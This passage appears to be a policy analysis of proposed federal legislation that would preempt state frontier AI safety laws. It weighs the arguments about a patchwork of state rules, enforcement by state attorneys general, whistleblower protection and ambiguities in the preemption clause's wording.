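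Supporters of a single national rule want to avoid a patchwork of state laws. King argues that these laws could duplicate or even contradict one another, forcing companies to make different products for different states. Duplication is the more convincing complaint, because minimum rules seldom conflict. A company can usually satisfy them all by meeting the strictest. For example, a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. A conflict could arise if one state required developers to publish test details that another required them to keep secret.

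Another argument for federal rules is that developers are unlikely to train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state can in effect set a national rule that people elsewhere never voted for. Trahan's office adds that states would keep a role in enforcement. Under the July bill, state attorneys general who opt in could receive developers' reports and sue over violations, so enforcement could continue even if the federal government lost interest.

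Opponents reply that enforcement achieves little if the federal standard is weak. In their September letter, ARI and its allies urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Three states have enacted frontier safety laws while Congress has enacted none, and the June draft borrowed from those laws. If an Under Secretary wrote weak requirements for frameworks, no state could compensate with stricter disclosure or audits. Federal officials can also influence states without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Republican legislator's frontier AI bill in Utah died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter about it.

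Whistleblower protection is also disputed. The June draft protected whistleblowers throughout the AI industry, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the July bill dropped the protection while still inviting the public to report incidents. An employee could therefore lose their job for telling the Under Secretary about a skipped test. California's protection would probably survive because it falls outside the three areas the bill takes over, but it covers only some employees.

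The preemption clause's wording could have odd results. "New" obligations might mean only those in future state laws, which would leave SB 53 in force, although the sponsors clearly intend to displace it. The clause would take effect immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the clause covers existing laws, California might be unable to enforce its framework requirement for a year before the federal one begins. The three areas it would preempt don't clearly include a duty of care, so a state might lose the power to require a published framework but keep the power to ban unreasonably risky releases, even though such a ban would burden developers much more.

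The leading companies sell throughout the country, so a federal rule and a strict California rule would both bind all of them. Competition between developers therefore doesn't settle the dispute over preemption. Preemption mainly affects how strict the minimum rules are and who can tighten them if they prove too weak. Congress could limit the risk from preemption by displacing each state duty only once the matching federal duty is in force, and by returning power to the states if the Under Secretary misses a deadline.
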